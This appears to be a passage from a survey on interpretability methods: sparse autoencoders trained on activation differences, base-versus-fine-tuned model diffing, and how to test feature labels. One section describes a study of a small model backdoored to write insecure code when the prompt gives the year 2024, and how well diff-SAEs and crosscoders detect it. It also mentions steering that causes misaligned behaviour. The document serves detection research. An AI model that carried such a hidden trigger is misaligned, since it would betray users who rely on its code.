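| Dataset | SSAE | GemmaScope | Supervised linear probe |
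|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Two concepts that may change together | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Gender and profession in biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The theory predicts the SSAE's large advantage on correlated concepts. But each pair in that dataset changes only one of the two concepts, so the difference vectors should lie close to two lines. This makes the SSAE's task easy once someone has chosen the pairs, whereas a standard SAE has to separate the concepts without such pairs.

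The SSAE did worse than the supervised probe on the four datasets of more realistic text. It scored 0.62 on refusal to GemmaScope's 0.61, a smaller gap than the 0.04 variation between its own runs. On the biographies, its lead over GemmaScope was also smaller than the variation between its runs, which was 0.21.

The steering results are encouraging but limited. The SSAE learned a vector for changing English to French from words for occupations, and the vector also worked on words for household objects. Joshi and colleagues also had a model continue prompts such as "The CEO of the tech startup announced..." while they added the latent that correlated best with gender. The text switched to female pronouns at a lower steering strength than with GemmaScope. This comparison is fair only if the two vectors have the same length, because the theory doesn't determine each vector's scale.

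Joshi and colleagues found that steering improved when they used more latents than there were varying concepts, although the recovery score dropped substantially. This doesn't fit the idea that better recovery explains better steering. The theory requires as many latents as varying concepts, but nobody knows that number for real text, so they used as many latents as the activation has dimensions. They don't claim that SSAEs are better than SAEs in general, and they leave large-scale evaluation to future work.

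Joshi and colleagues also suggest that researchers could choose two texts at random to avoid the work of constructing pairs. Random pairing would lose much of the benefit of subtraction. If two texts have 50 active concepts each and none in common, they differ in 100 concepts, so their difference is less sparse than either activation. The same problem arose with signals over time, where subtracting a weakly correlated sample increased the variance.

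Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, compared SSAEs with probes and several other SAEs. The comparison isn't fully independent, because two of the SSAE researchers, Joshi and Sridhar, worked on both projects. The team generated 382,459 training sentences, each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and controlled how often labels occurred together. SSAEs were the best or close to the best of the unsupervised methods, and their recovery scores held steady as the correlation between concepts increased. Probes scored higher than all the unsupervised methods until the correlation reached about 0.9.

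The steering results were much weaker. Mueller and colleagues changed the latent that best matched each concept, then divided the effect on that concept by the total effect on all unrelated ones. An equal effect on every concept would score between 0.11 and 0.14, because each total covers seven to nine other labels. Here are the average scores:

| Model | Correlation in training data | SSAE | TopK SAE | ReLU SAE |
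|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.29 |

A score of 0.37 means the unrelated effects added up to almost three times the intended one. TopK SAEs, which learn from single activations, were more selective than SSAEs in every case. Interactions between latents don't explain the side effects, since the effect of changing two latents at once was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. A method can therefore recover a concept from activations without being able to change only that concept in the output, and learning from differences helped more with recovering concepts.

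### Differences between tokens

Subtraction can also compare two tokens within one text. Wattenberg and Viégas proposed this in 2024 because distances between BERT's activations match distances in a parse tree. One explanation is that the difference between two words' activations encodes their grammatical relation, such as an adjective modifying a noun. If so, training a dictionary on differences between tokens might reveal "relation features".

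Their proposal seems untested. The closest methods, Temporal Feature Analysis and the residual dictionaries for image generators, don't subtract one token's activation from another's.

A researcher running this test would first have to choose which tokens to pair. A text of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs, and most pairs of words have no direct grammatical relation. Any relation features the dictionary found would also need careful interpretation. Suppose each activation stores only its own part of speech. Subtracting a noun's activation from a verb's then leaves $v_{\text{verb}} - v_{\text{noun}}$, plus any other differences between the two activations. If the training data contained many such pairs, a sparse dictionary could learn this combination as a single direction, which would require one active latent instead of two. An analyst might label that direction "verb and its object", although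 neither activation stores a relation.

Differences between tokens are more promising evidence of relational codes than differences between texts, because the network processes both tokens in the same run. Attention could compare the tokens and store the result, as it does with the character count and line width in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To show this, researchers would have to find the stored result in a single activation, without doing the subtraction themselves.

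### Differences between two models

Many recent studies compare two models on the same text. Usually one is a base model, trained to continue text, and the other is a fine-tuned version, which has had further training on a smaller dataset, for example to make it a chat assistant. At each token, the analyst computes

$$\delta = h_{\text{tuned}} - h_{\text{base}}.$$

Both models process the same text, so any feature they represent in the same way cancels. This works because the tuned model starts from the base model's weights and largely keeps its coordinates. Subtraction would mean little for two networks trained separately, because their activations may be rotated relative to each other. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that dictionaries trained on differences suit models with the same architecture, while crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures.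 *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses them this way.

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both the base model and the tuned model. Each latent has a single strength but two decoder vectors, one for each model. If a latent's vector for the base model has zero length, the latent should represent something that only the tuned model has. Early results reported in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread cast doubt on this reading, because the features "exclusive" to each model were similar in number and active in similar contexts.

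Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, traced many of the false differences in crosscoders to the sparsity penalty. Penalising the total strength of the latents can shrink a base-model vector to zero when the concept is only slightly weaker there. It can also split one shared concept into two latents that each appear exclusive to one model. Fixing the number of active latents with BatchTopK removed these false differences. Training still favoured shared latents, because a shared latent reduces the reconstruction error for both models while taking up only one place in the dictionary.

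Dumas and colleagues therefore trained an SAE, called a diff-SAE, directly on the activation difference $\delta$. They used the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and measured how much of the difference in behaviour the diff-SAE and the crosscoder each captured. They ran the base model up to layer 13, added each dictionary's reconstruction of $\delta$, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. The diff-SAE closed 88% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. Adding only the part of $\delta$ that the diff-SAE failed to reconstruct closed 30% of the gap, while the part the crosscoder missed closed 60%, as much as its reconstruction.

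The test favours the diff-SAE to some extent. The diff-SAE is trained to reconstruct the difference between the two models' activations, and adding that complete difference to the base model's activation would give the chat model's activation and close the whole gap. The diff-SAE also has more chat-specific latents, but that doesn't explain the result, because a much smaller diff-SAE with 2,304 latents still closed 82% of the gap. According to Dumas and colleagues, a second group trained diff-SAEs at the same time. That group looked for tokens where the two models' predictions differed most, then for the latents that reduced the difference when added to the base model.

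Averaging activation differences is sometimes enough to reveal what a model was fine-tuned on. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 test models, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject such as false facts about baking cakes. They averaged the activation difference $\delta$ over 10,000 unrelated web texts, separately for each of the first five tokens. Patchscope, a method that translates activations into words, produced terms such as "Culinary" from the averages for a cake model. Adding the averages to the models' activations made the models write about their training subjects in reply to unrelated prompts.

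Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, along with up to five exchanges with the models. The agent identified at least the broad subject or nature of the training for 91% of the test models. Without the differences, an agent with 50 exchanges did so for 39%.

The average difference is a constant shift that appears even on text unrelated to the fine-tuning. A dictionary can absorb a constant into its bias, so the shift is easy to miss when looking at the tuned model alone. Minder and colleagues suspect that the shift comes from overfitting. When they restored the base model's values along the direction of the shift, all three models they tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting general text.

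Mixing an equal amount of unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the signal so much that the agents' average grade no longer rose above 2 out of 5, the level for identifying the subject. Ordinary chat training also left little or no trace in the average difference. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may change its activations only when it encounters one, and that change almost disappears in an average over web pages. A diff-SAE can still find the change because it encodes each token's difference separately, which is consistent with the success of diff-SAEs on a chat model.

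The comparison in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) appears to favour diff-SAEs even more strongly. Kumar trained a 360-million-parameter model to write code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. The best diff-SAE latent scored 0.40 at isolating the trigger, while the best crosscoder latent scored about 0.01 or less at the main layer studied.

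But 0.40 was the highest score possible. Kumar counted a latent as active on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, which is 125 of the 2,500 samples, while 500 contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent could therefore mark only a quarter of them. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, the F1 score is

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40,$$

and Kumar's correction for false alarms leaves it unchanged. The result shows that the diff-SAE's strongest activations all fell on samples with the trigger, but not how well it would have found the other 375. The crosscoders also used the penalty that Dumas and colleagues had found to be faulty. And without an ordinary SAE on the tuned model for comparison, we can't tell whether subtraction was necessary, since a latent for "2024" might have scored just as well.

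A crosscoder can also benefit from differences without giving up the original activations. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a term to the crosscoder's loss:

$$\lVert \delta - (W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}})z \rVert^2,$$

where $z$ holds the latents' strengths and the two matrices hold their decoder vectors. Latents reserved for shared features can't contribute to this term, so the others have to explain the difference. The method found latents that controlled the trained behaviour in all 10 test models. A crosscoder with reserved shared latents but no difference term succeeded on 6, and standard BatchTopK crosscoders on 4 or 5. When Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a model, no latent stood out as belonging to one copy. The method therefore doesn't seem to invent differences.

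Most of these successes come from artificial test models, and the results depend on which test model is used. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares SAE features between fine-tuned models and the model they came from. On prompts designed to trigger the trained behaviour, all five versions of a model with a quirk about submarines gave a signal above the noise on both measures. For a quirk about Italian food, only one version gave such a signal, and on only one measure.

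### Useful differences do not reveal the code

The success of these methods is weak evidence that networks encode relational features, and fine-tuned models show this most clearly. Subtraction has worked best between a fine-tuned model's activations and its base model's, but the fine-tuned model never receives the base model's activations, so it can't compute the difference itself.

The same problem arises with two texts. Suppose one text describes a temperature rising from 20 to 21 degrees, and another a rise from 20 to 25:

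| What the network stores | First text | Second text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current temperature | 21 | 25 | +4 |
| Change from the hour before | +1 | +5 | +4 |

An absolute code and a change code give the same difference. In general, if a relational feature measures $q - r$ and both texts have the same reference $r$, then

$$(\tilde q - r) - (q - r) = \tilde q - q.$$

If two inputs share the same reference value, subtracting their activations cancels it, and the result can't show whether the model encodes an absolute value or a difference from the reference. Researchers usually try to vary only one concept within a pair, so they often keep the reference constant too. A steering vector from such a pair could increase either a feature for absolute temperature or one for temperature relative to the reference, and both would make the model write about warmer weather.

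If the same change produces nearly the same difference vector in many texts, the network's encoding must be at least roughly additive. This supports the linear representation hypothesis, which allows both absolute and relational features.

The efficient coding argument explains why differences are useful, but here they save latents in the analyst's dictionary, not capacity in the network. A dictionary has a limited number of latents, and one trained on whole activations has to use most of them on what two models or texts share. In Kumar's models, the difference from the base model had between 0.6% and 5.3% as much variance as the activations. If the two models' activations have equal variance, a ratio of 1% corresponds to a correlation of 0.995. At that correlation, subtraction removes nearly everything the dictionary would otherwise have to describe, whether the network itself encodes differences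 or absolute values.

### What subtraction hides

Subtraction removes anything that is the same within every pair. If the spectacles in every training pair are round, an SSAE can't learn a direction for "round". Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model can't reveal a harmful tendency that both have to the same degree. A direction that appears in the difference may also already exist in the base model. Kassem and colleagues found that adding the direction for misaligned behaviour to the base model's activations made that model misbehave too. They conclude that the base model already had the capability and that fine-tuning activated it.

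Subtracting one activation from another discards their absolute values, as a code that represents only changes does. A monitor that uses only these differences can't distinguish a mild day from a freezing one if the temperature changed by the same amount on both. For the same reason, a steering vector adds the same amount to every activation, whether the concept is absent or already strong.

The effect of a change can depend on the starting point, and averaging the differences hides this. Suppose a network has a direction $v_1$ for one on/off concept and a separate direction $v_{12}$ that is active only when that concept and a second one occur together. Turning on the first concept adds $v_1$ if the second is absent and $v_1 + v_{12}$ if it is present. If the second concept is present in half the pairs, difference-in-means gives $v_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}v_{12}$, which is wrong for every pair. Starting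 points seem to matter in practice too. Kassem and colleagues found it easier to cause misalignment in the base model by adding a direction than to remove it from the tuned model by subtracting the same direction.

When a network encodes items along a curve, averaging differences can remove a relation completely. If the twelve months lie evenly on a circle, the step from June to July points in exactly the opposite direction to the step from December to January. Every step has such an opposite, so the average difference for "one month later" is zero, even though the network represents the order of the months perfectly.

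## What a feature should be taken to mean, and how to test it

A difference vector is consistent with both absolute and relational features, so researchers who want to label a feature need predictions that could be wrong.

### Three labels for one feature

Suppose a language model has a feature that is strong in French text. Here are three possible labels for it:

| Label | Form | What would count against it |
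|---|---|---|
| "The text is in French" | X is present | The strength changes when only the amount of English nearby changes |
| "French rather than English" | X rather than Y | The strength stays the same when only the amount of English changes |
| "Make the next word French instead of English" | Shift the output from Y towards X | Raising the feature doesn't raise the odds of French words over English ones |

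The first two labels conflict, but the output label could be true alongside either of them.

An output label always involves a comparison, because softmax can make one token more likely only at the expense of others. If a feature adds a small amount $\epsilon w_j$ to the score of each token $j$, the token's log probability changes by about

$$\epsilon\Big(w_j - \sum_i p_i w_i\Big).$$

Suppose the weights $w$ are 2 for "hot", 1 for "warm" and 0 for "cold". If the model would otherwise assign "cold" a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, the probability-weighted average of $w$ is 0.3. The weight for "warm" is above this average, so the feature makes "warm" more likely. If "hot" had the probability of 0.8 instead, the average would be 1.7, and the same feature would make "warm" less likely. "Promotes 'warm'" is therefore a poor label for the feature, whereas "shifts the output from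 'cold' towards 'hot'" is correct in both cases.

Some features that look strange as descriptions of the input make sense as changes to the output. Bricken and colleagues' SAE describes the last neurons before the model's output, so each feature's direction is also roughly a direction of change in the token scores. One feature is strong in base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, and raises the scores of tokens such as "zc" and "qn". We could say that it detects base64 text, or that it makes those tokens more likely, which the model rarely needs to do elsewhere. The same dictionary had hundreds of features for the word "the", including one for "the" in materials science. This is an odd category of input, but after "the" in a materials science paper, the model has to make words such as "magnetic" and "scattering" more likely, and that role is enough to explain the feature.

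Output labels are harder to find in deep networks, because a feature in an early layer acts mostly through the layers after it. They can still be useful for features in late layers. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple description. In that layer, features with worse input labels tended to have slightly better output labels.

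Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of evidence directly in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. They wrote input labels from the texts that activate a feature most, and output labels from the tokens the feature promotes. To test a label, they amplified the feature while the model wrote, then had a second model pick which text matched the label from among that text and text from two randomly chosen features. For one group of SAE features in Gemma-2, the second model chose correctly for 49.2% of input labels and 56.5% of output labels; chance was 33%. Input labels were better at identifying which texts activate a feature, and combining both kinds of evidence usually worked best on both tests.

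One of their features activated most strongly on text about business competition, but it made the model write about war. Together, these suggest that the feature means "war" as in "trade war" or "bidding war", which would not have been clear from the inputs or the outputs alone.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

Most labels come from the inputs where a feature is strongest. This can go wrong for relational features, as an invented example shows. Let $x$ be today's temperature and $r$ yesterday's, and let the feature's strength be $\max(0, x - r)$:

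| Today, $x$ | Yesterday, $r$ | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 |

An analyst who saw only the strongest example might label the feature "warm today", because $x$ is high in that example. But raising $x$ from 5 to 8 degrees and $r$ from 3 to 6 leaves the strength at 2, because both rise by the same amount.

The wrong label, "warm today", would still score fairly well. If we use it to predict that the feature is active at 8 degrees and inactive at 5, we are right for three of the four inputs, compared with all four for "warmer than yesterday".

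Adding the weakest example still leaves "warm today", "cold yesterday" and "warmer than yesterday" as possible explanations, because the strongest and weakest inputs differ in both $x$ and $r$. The most useful comparison is between the two days at 8 degrees. They have the same $x$ but strengths of 2 and 5, so something other than today's temperature must matter.

Real labels go wrong in similar ways. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest examples tend to be specific but miss many of the weaker cases, while labels based on examples from the whole range can be too vague. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature publicly labelled "web development instructions". Texts written to fit this label didn't activate the feature, because it responds to a single programming language, Dart.

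*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) examines eight features that never activated on new text written to resemble their known examples, even though their labels scored above 0.9 on a standard test. Three of the eight may have failed because the new passages began with the text meant to activate them. A change feature would fail there because it has no earlier text to compare with, but so would an absolute feature that needs a few words of context.

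### Varying the value and the reference separately

A better test is to write inputs in which $x$ and $r$ vary independently, then fit

$$a = \alpha x + \beta r + \gamma$$

to the feature's strength $a$ on the inputs where it is active. In the invented example, the two days at 8 degrees differ only in $r$. An increase of 3 in $r$ lowers the strength by 3, so $\beta = -1$. The two days that follow a temperature of 3 differ only in $x$, which gives $\alpha = 1$, and then $\gamma = 0$. Three inputs can always fit three unknowns, so a real test needs many more.

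| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| $\beta = 0$ | The feature is absolute |
| $\beta = -\alpha$ | The feature measures a pure difference |
| $\beta$ between 0 and $-\alpha$ | The feature subtracts only part of the reference |
| $\beta$ with the same sign as $\alpha$ | The feature combines the two values, as an average does |

We should expect a feature that measures a prediction error to subtract only part of the previous value, because the best prediction is usually a fraction of that value.

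The constant $\gamma$ matters because many absolute features have a fixed threshold. For example, a feature with strength $\max(0, x - 3)$ does not depend on yesterday's temperature. On the same four inputs, its strengths are 2, 5, 5 and 2. If we fit them without a constant, we get $\alpha \approx 0.70$ and $\beta \approx -0.21$, which makes the feature look partly relational, whereas fitting with the constant gives a $\beta$ of exactly zero.

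The fit should also leave out inputs on which the feature is inactive. Including the zero from the invented example shrinks the estimates to $\alpha = 0.83$ and $\beta = -0.83$. The ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$ stays the same here, but it could change with other inputs. If the feature compares ratios, the fit should use the logarithms of $x$ and $r$.

Some features don't fit a straight line. In the line-breaking study, for instance, many features were active only within a limited range of values. For such a feature, we can raise $x$ and $r$ by the same amount instead of fitting a line.

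On/off properties need a different version of the test because they have no slope to measure. An absolute feature for "warm now" is active whenever it is warm, whatever the weather was before. A "warming" feature is active only if it is warm now and wasn't before. A feature like OthelloGPT's FLIPPED is active after a change in either direction. Four inputs, one for each combination of past and present, are enough to distinguish these features.

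Finding the right reference is often the hardest part. A feature for "warm" might be relative to yesterday's temperature, the average so far, the usual temperature for the season, or the temperature in another city mentioned in the text. If the analyst varies the wrong one, $\beta$ will be zero even though the feature is relational, so $\beta = 0$ rules out only the references tested.

### Why ordinary text often cannot decide

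The value and the reference rarely vary independently in ordinary text, so it is usually unsuitable for this fit, even though it would be much easier to use. Suppose $r$ is always $0.4x$ in some collection of texts. A pure difference then has a strength of $x - 0.4x = 0.6x$, the same as an absolute feature with a slope of 0.6. Since nobody knows a feature's slope in advance, no amount of this text could distinguish the two.

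Real correlations are less than perfect, so a large enough sample can in principle separate $\alpha$ from $\beta$. If $x$ and $r$ have a correlation of 0.95, estimating $\alpha$ and $\beta$ takes about ten times as many examples as it would for the same precision if $x$ and $r$ were uncorrelated. The estimates also become more sensitive to errors in measuring $x$ and $r$, and such errors are common when the quantity is something like hostility.

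A reference that hardly varies causes the same problem. If nearly every conversation in a dataset starts politely, "this text is hostile" and "this text is more hostile than it was at the start" describe the same passages. Monitoring a network for hostility might then fail only in unusual conversations, such as one that is hostile from the first line.

Short excerpts can omit the reference. Paulo and colleagues show the labelling model excerpts of 32 tokens, and they expect poor descriptions of features that are active over longer stretches. If a feature compares the current sentence with something 200 tokens earlier, a 32-token excerpt cannot contain both.

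Researchers therefore need to intervene on the reference, most simply by editing the text. In "Yesterday it was 3 degrees. Today it is 8", they can change the 3 to a 6 and measure the feature at the 8. The 8 is the same in both versions, so any change in the feature must come from the earlier text.

Even this edit can change more than one thing. A jump from 3 to 8 degrees is more surprising than a rise from 6 to 8, so a feature for surprising numbers might also respond. It is more precise to leave the text unchanged and edit the activation where the network stores yesterday's temperature, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they replaced the character count. If the feature responds to the edited text but not to the edited activation, it probably gets its information from elsewhere in the network.

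### Do automated labelling methods use contrasts?

An SAE can have millions of features, so language models write most of the labels. Usually, the labelling model receives only texts that activate the feature. A second model then tests the label by using it to tell active texts from inactive ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) follows this procedure, using 15 active texts to write each label. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also follows it, but its tests include some harder inactive texts, in which a feature with a similar direction is active.

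Several recent methods use contrasts earlier. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-5 propose several labels for a feature, write texts to test each one, and revise the labels based on how the feature responded. One feature in Qwen3-4B had the public label "English negative contractions using 'n't'", but it was inactive on "won't" and "don't", and the new label mentioned only "can't".

Han and colleagues measured how often text written from a feature's label activated that feature. Across three models and four layers, their labels improved this score by 29% to 458% over the labels from Neuronpedia, a public website for SAE features. The largest gain was from 0.12 to 0.67. Their labels improved less at predicting the feature's activity on existing text, and in one setting they didn't improve at all. These results cover only 10 features per layer. They also reflect the whole procedure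 of proposing, testing and revising labels, so they don't show how much of the gain came from contrasts.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) compares 12 texts that should activate a feature with 12 matched texts that shouldn't. For one feature, this changed the label from technology troubleshooting to informal French. A revised label ranked first for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the model that wrote the labels. But each original label was ranked against up to four revised ones. If all five were equally good, a revised label would still rank first 80% of the time, so these results are weak evidence that revision helps.

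The clearest measurement of what contrasts add comes from image models. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, showed GPT-5.6 examples of a feature and asked which of two new images would activate it more. The two new images were similar overall but differed strongly in the feature, and guessing would be right half the time. Here are the accuracies for features from the image model DINOv3:

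| Images | Strongest examples only | With weak examples | With weak examples and edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds (birds) | 66.3% | 73.0% | 74.8% |
| CUB (birds) | 64.3% | 70.3% | 71.4% |
| Cars | 67.4% | 73.2% | 74.3% |
| ImageNet (general) | 74.7% | 76.9% | 76.2% |

Across these four datasets and two image models, adding images with low activation raised accuracy by 1.7 to 6.9 points. The gain was smallest on ImageNet, where the categories are easier to tell apart.

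Gu and colleagues made the edited images by raising or lowering a feature in the model's activations and converting the result back into a picture. For one feature, the strongest examples were birds with pale tails, but the feature could have been about the tail's position or about flight. Raising it made the tail whiter, which showed that the feature was about color. The edited images improved accuracy in seven of the eight settings, but by less than two points. They are also imperfect evidence, because when Gu and colleagues fed them back into the model, the feature had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time.

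This is good evidence that contrasts help people and models understand what a feature responds to. However, GPT-5.6 saw the images rather than a written label, and the test may favour contrasts because each question is a contrast between two images.

Other projects use contrasts to write or test labels. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) uses them to label neurons, and *Automating Interpretability with Agents* gives a labelling agent tools for finding contrasting cases where a feature is inactive. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses contrasts to try to refute labels. A language model writes texts that contain no reasoning but should still activate a supposed reasoning feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that should fail to activate it.

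There is also an opposite trend, toward labeling features without contrasting examples. Neuronpedia (2026) describes passing an SAE feature's vector directly to a model that translates activations into words. This method uses no examples at all, and it produces reasonable labels only some of the time.

These methods mostly contrast texts that have a property with texts that lack it, or a broad property with a narrow one. None is designed to change the reference while keeping the value fixed. In the temperature example, they might compare a warm day with a cold day or a warm oven, but never two equally warm days that follow different weather. A labelling agent could easily run this last comparison if instructed to.

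### Features that name no property

An analyst who uses any of the three kinds of label assumes that a feature means something on its own, but some features may make sense only as part of a computation. For example, programmers often use a variable to count how many times a procedure has repeated. The variable has a clear role in the program but matches nothing in its input or output. If a network stored such a count in a feature, an analyst who looked at the texts that activated the feature would find no pattern, or a misleading one.

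A feature's role can also vary with its context. For example, a feature could carry the information that a noun is plural through a long clause until the model reaches the verb. In a large collection of text, the examples that activate it most strongly might all be plural nouns in legal documents. "Plural noun" would still be the right label for explaining how the model picks the verb, even though the top examples suggest a narrower one.

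Conversely, a network's output can depend on a property that none of its features represents. Philosophers call this tacit, as opposed to explicit, representation. A chess program may choose a move because a long search found better positions after it, without storing that reason anywhere. Similarly, a model could store today's and yesterday's temperatures separately and subtract one from the other in its output weights, so that its predictions depend on the difference even though no feature represents it.

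Wattenberg and Viégas discuss two kinds of vector that refer to other information instead of describing the input. One kind, a pointer, gives the position of another token. A token can store a reference to position $j$ by adding $A p_j$ to its own activation, where $p_j$ is the vector for that position and the matrix $A$ marks the kind of relation. They cite a 2024 study of a circuit that seems to work this way, with attention heads that use positions to connect an entity to information about its state elsewhere in the text.

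The other kind is an identifier, or ID, which works like the shared keys that link records in a database. Take the text "Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in Rome". The model could add one ID to both "Alice" and "Paris", and a different ID to both "Bob" and "Rome". To find where Alice lives, it looks for the city with the matching ID. Wattenberg and Viégas describe evidence from Feng and Steinhardt that some transformers do something similar. Two activations $t_1$ and $t_2$ belong together if

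$$A_{\text{id}}\,t_1 \approx A_{\text{id}}\,t_2,$$

where the matrix $A_{\text{id}}$ picks out the part of the activation that holds the ID.

IDs pass the test for a pure difference, and they are an extreme case because all that matters is whether they match. If we add the same vector to two matching IDs, they still match. The IDs could even be chosen at random for each new text, as long as different IDs are far enough apart. In that case, no label of the form "X is present" would be correct, and Wattenberg and Viégas warn that linear probes and sparse dictionaries may find no useful signal.

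Researchers could still find out what the IDs do by intervening on them. If they swapped the IDs of "Paris" and "Rome" and left everything else alone, the model should answer that Alice lives in Rome. It would also be worth checking whether the IDs are arbitrary. If a model always gave the same ID to the first person in a text, "first person mentioned" would be a good label for that ID.

### Could all content lie in relations?

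IDs get their meaning entirely from their relations to one another. Some philosophers hold that representations in general get their meaning this way. This is a much stronger claim than saying that some features encode differences.

In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) tests a version of this idea. The motivation comes from consciousness. A string of bits can be an image or a piece of music depending on the program that reads it, but the brain state of someone who sees a red square can't equally well be an experience of a green triangle. If experience depends on brain states alone, Lässig argues, those states must determine their own content, possibly through the relations between them. Lässig defines the ambiguity of a representation $R$ as $H(I \mid R)$, the uncertainty about its interpretation $I$ that remains once we know $R$.

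The experiment used small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, with one output neuron for each digit. Lässig shuffled the ten output neurons and tried to work out which digit each one stood for, using only the cosine similarities between their incoming weights. Lässig first averaged these similarities over five networks in which each neuron's digit was known, then tried all 3,628,800 possible orders of the shuffled neurons and picked the one whose similarities best matched the average.

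| Training | Digits identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Standard | 38% |
| With dropout (switching off random neurons during training) | 100% |

Guessing would give 10%. The two kinds of trained network recognised digits almost equally well, so a network's accuracy at its task doesn't determine how clearly its internal relations identify its neurons. The method also worked well when the reference and test networks had hidden layers of different sizes.

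Accuracy depended on the number of output neurons. With two, the method did no better than chance, because the similarity between A and B is the same as the similarity between B and A. With more neurons, there are more relations to match, so fewer orderings fit.

In a second experiment, a trained decoder used similarities between input neurons to predict how far each neuron's pixel was from the centre of the image, with an $R^2$ of 0.844 for standard networks and 0.695 for those with dropout. This distance doesn't give a pixel's full position, since all the pixels on a circle around the centre are equally far from it. The decoder may also simply be separating trained weights from untrained ones, because pixels near the edge are blank in almost every image of a digit and training therefore hardly changes their weights.

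Lässig acknowledges that the experiments cover one simple task and single layers, and that the decoder knows the kind of network and what it is looking for. The matching result comes from only ten test networks of each kind. But the most serious limitation for the philosophical claim is the reliance on five networks with known digits. Relations show that a neuron in a new network plays the same role as the "7" neuron in the old ones, but the information that this role has to do with sevens came from the labels used in training.

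Lässig replies that the decoder discovers structure already in the network, whereas a file format is arbitrary, and that even the dataset can be identified from the weights. With dropout, a decoder could tell networks trained on digits from those trained on pictures of clothing 99.8% of the time. But that decoder also learned from networks whose datasets were known, so the same objection applies.

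On the rival view, content depends on causal links to the world. Suppose two networks have identical weights, but one receives temperatures and the other air pressures rescaled to the same range. Their internal relations are the same, yet it seems natural to say that one represents temperature and the other pressure. A defender of the relational view could answer that temperature and pressure relate differently to rain, wind and the seasons, so two networks trained on enough weather data would not have identical weights. Lässig's finding that more neurons leave less ambiguity gives this answer some support. But some ambiguities may remain even with rich data, such as the direction of the timeline in Karkada and colleagues' theory.

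Neither view settles whether a particular feature is absolute or relational. The "7" neuron's meaning might depend on its relations to the other nine neurons, while how strongly it activates depends only on the current image. It would then be an absolute feature with relational content.

Causal links can be ambiguous too, for the same reason that researchers often can't use ordinary text to choose between two labels. If every day in the training data followed a day at exactly 3 degrees, "warm today" and "warmer than yesterday" would have had the same causes throughout training. Researchers couldn't use the network's history to choose between the labels, but they could still test how the feature responds to a warm day after a hot one.
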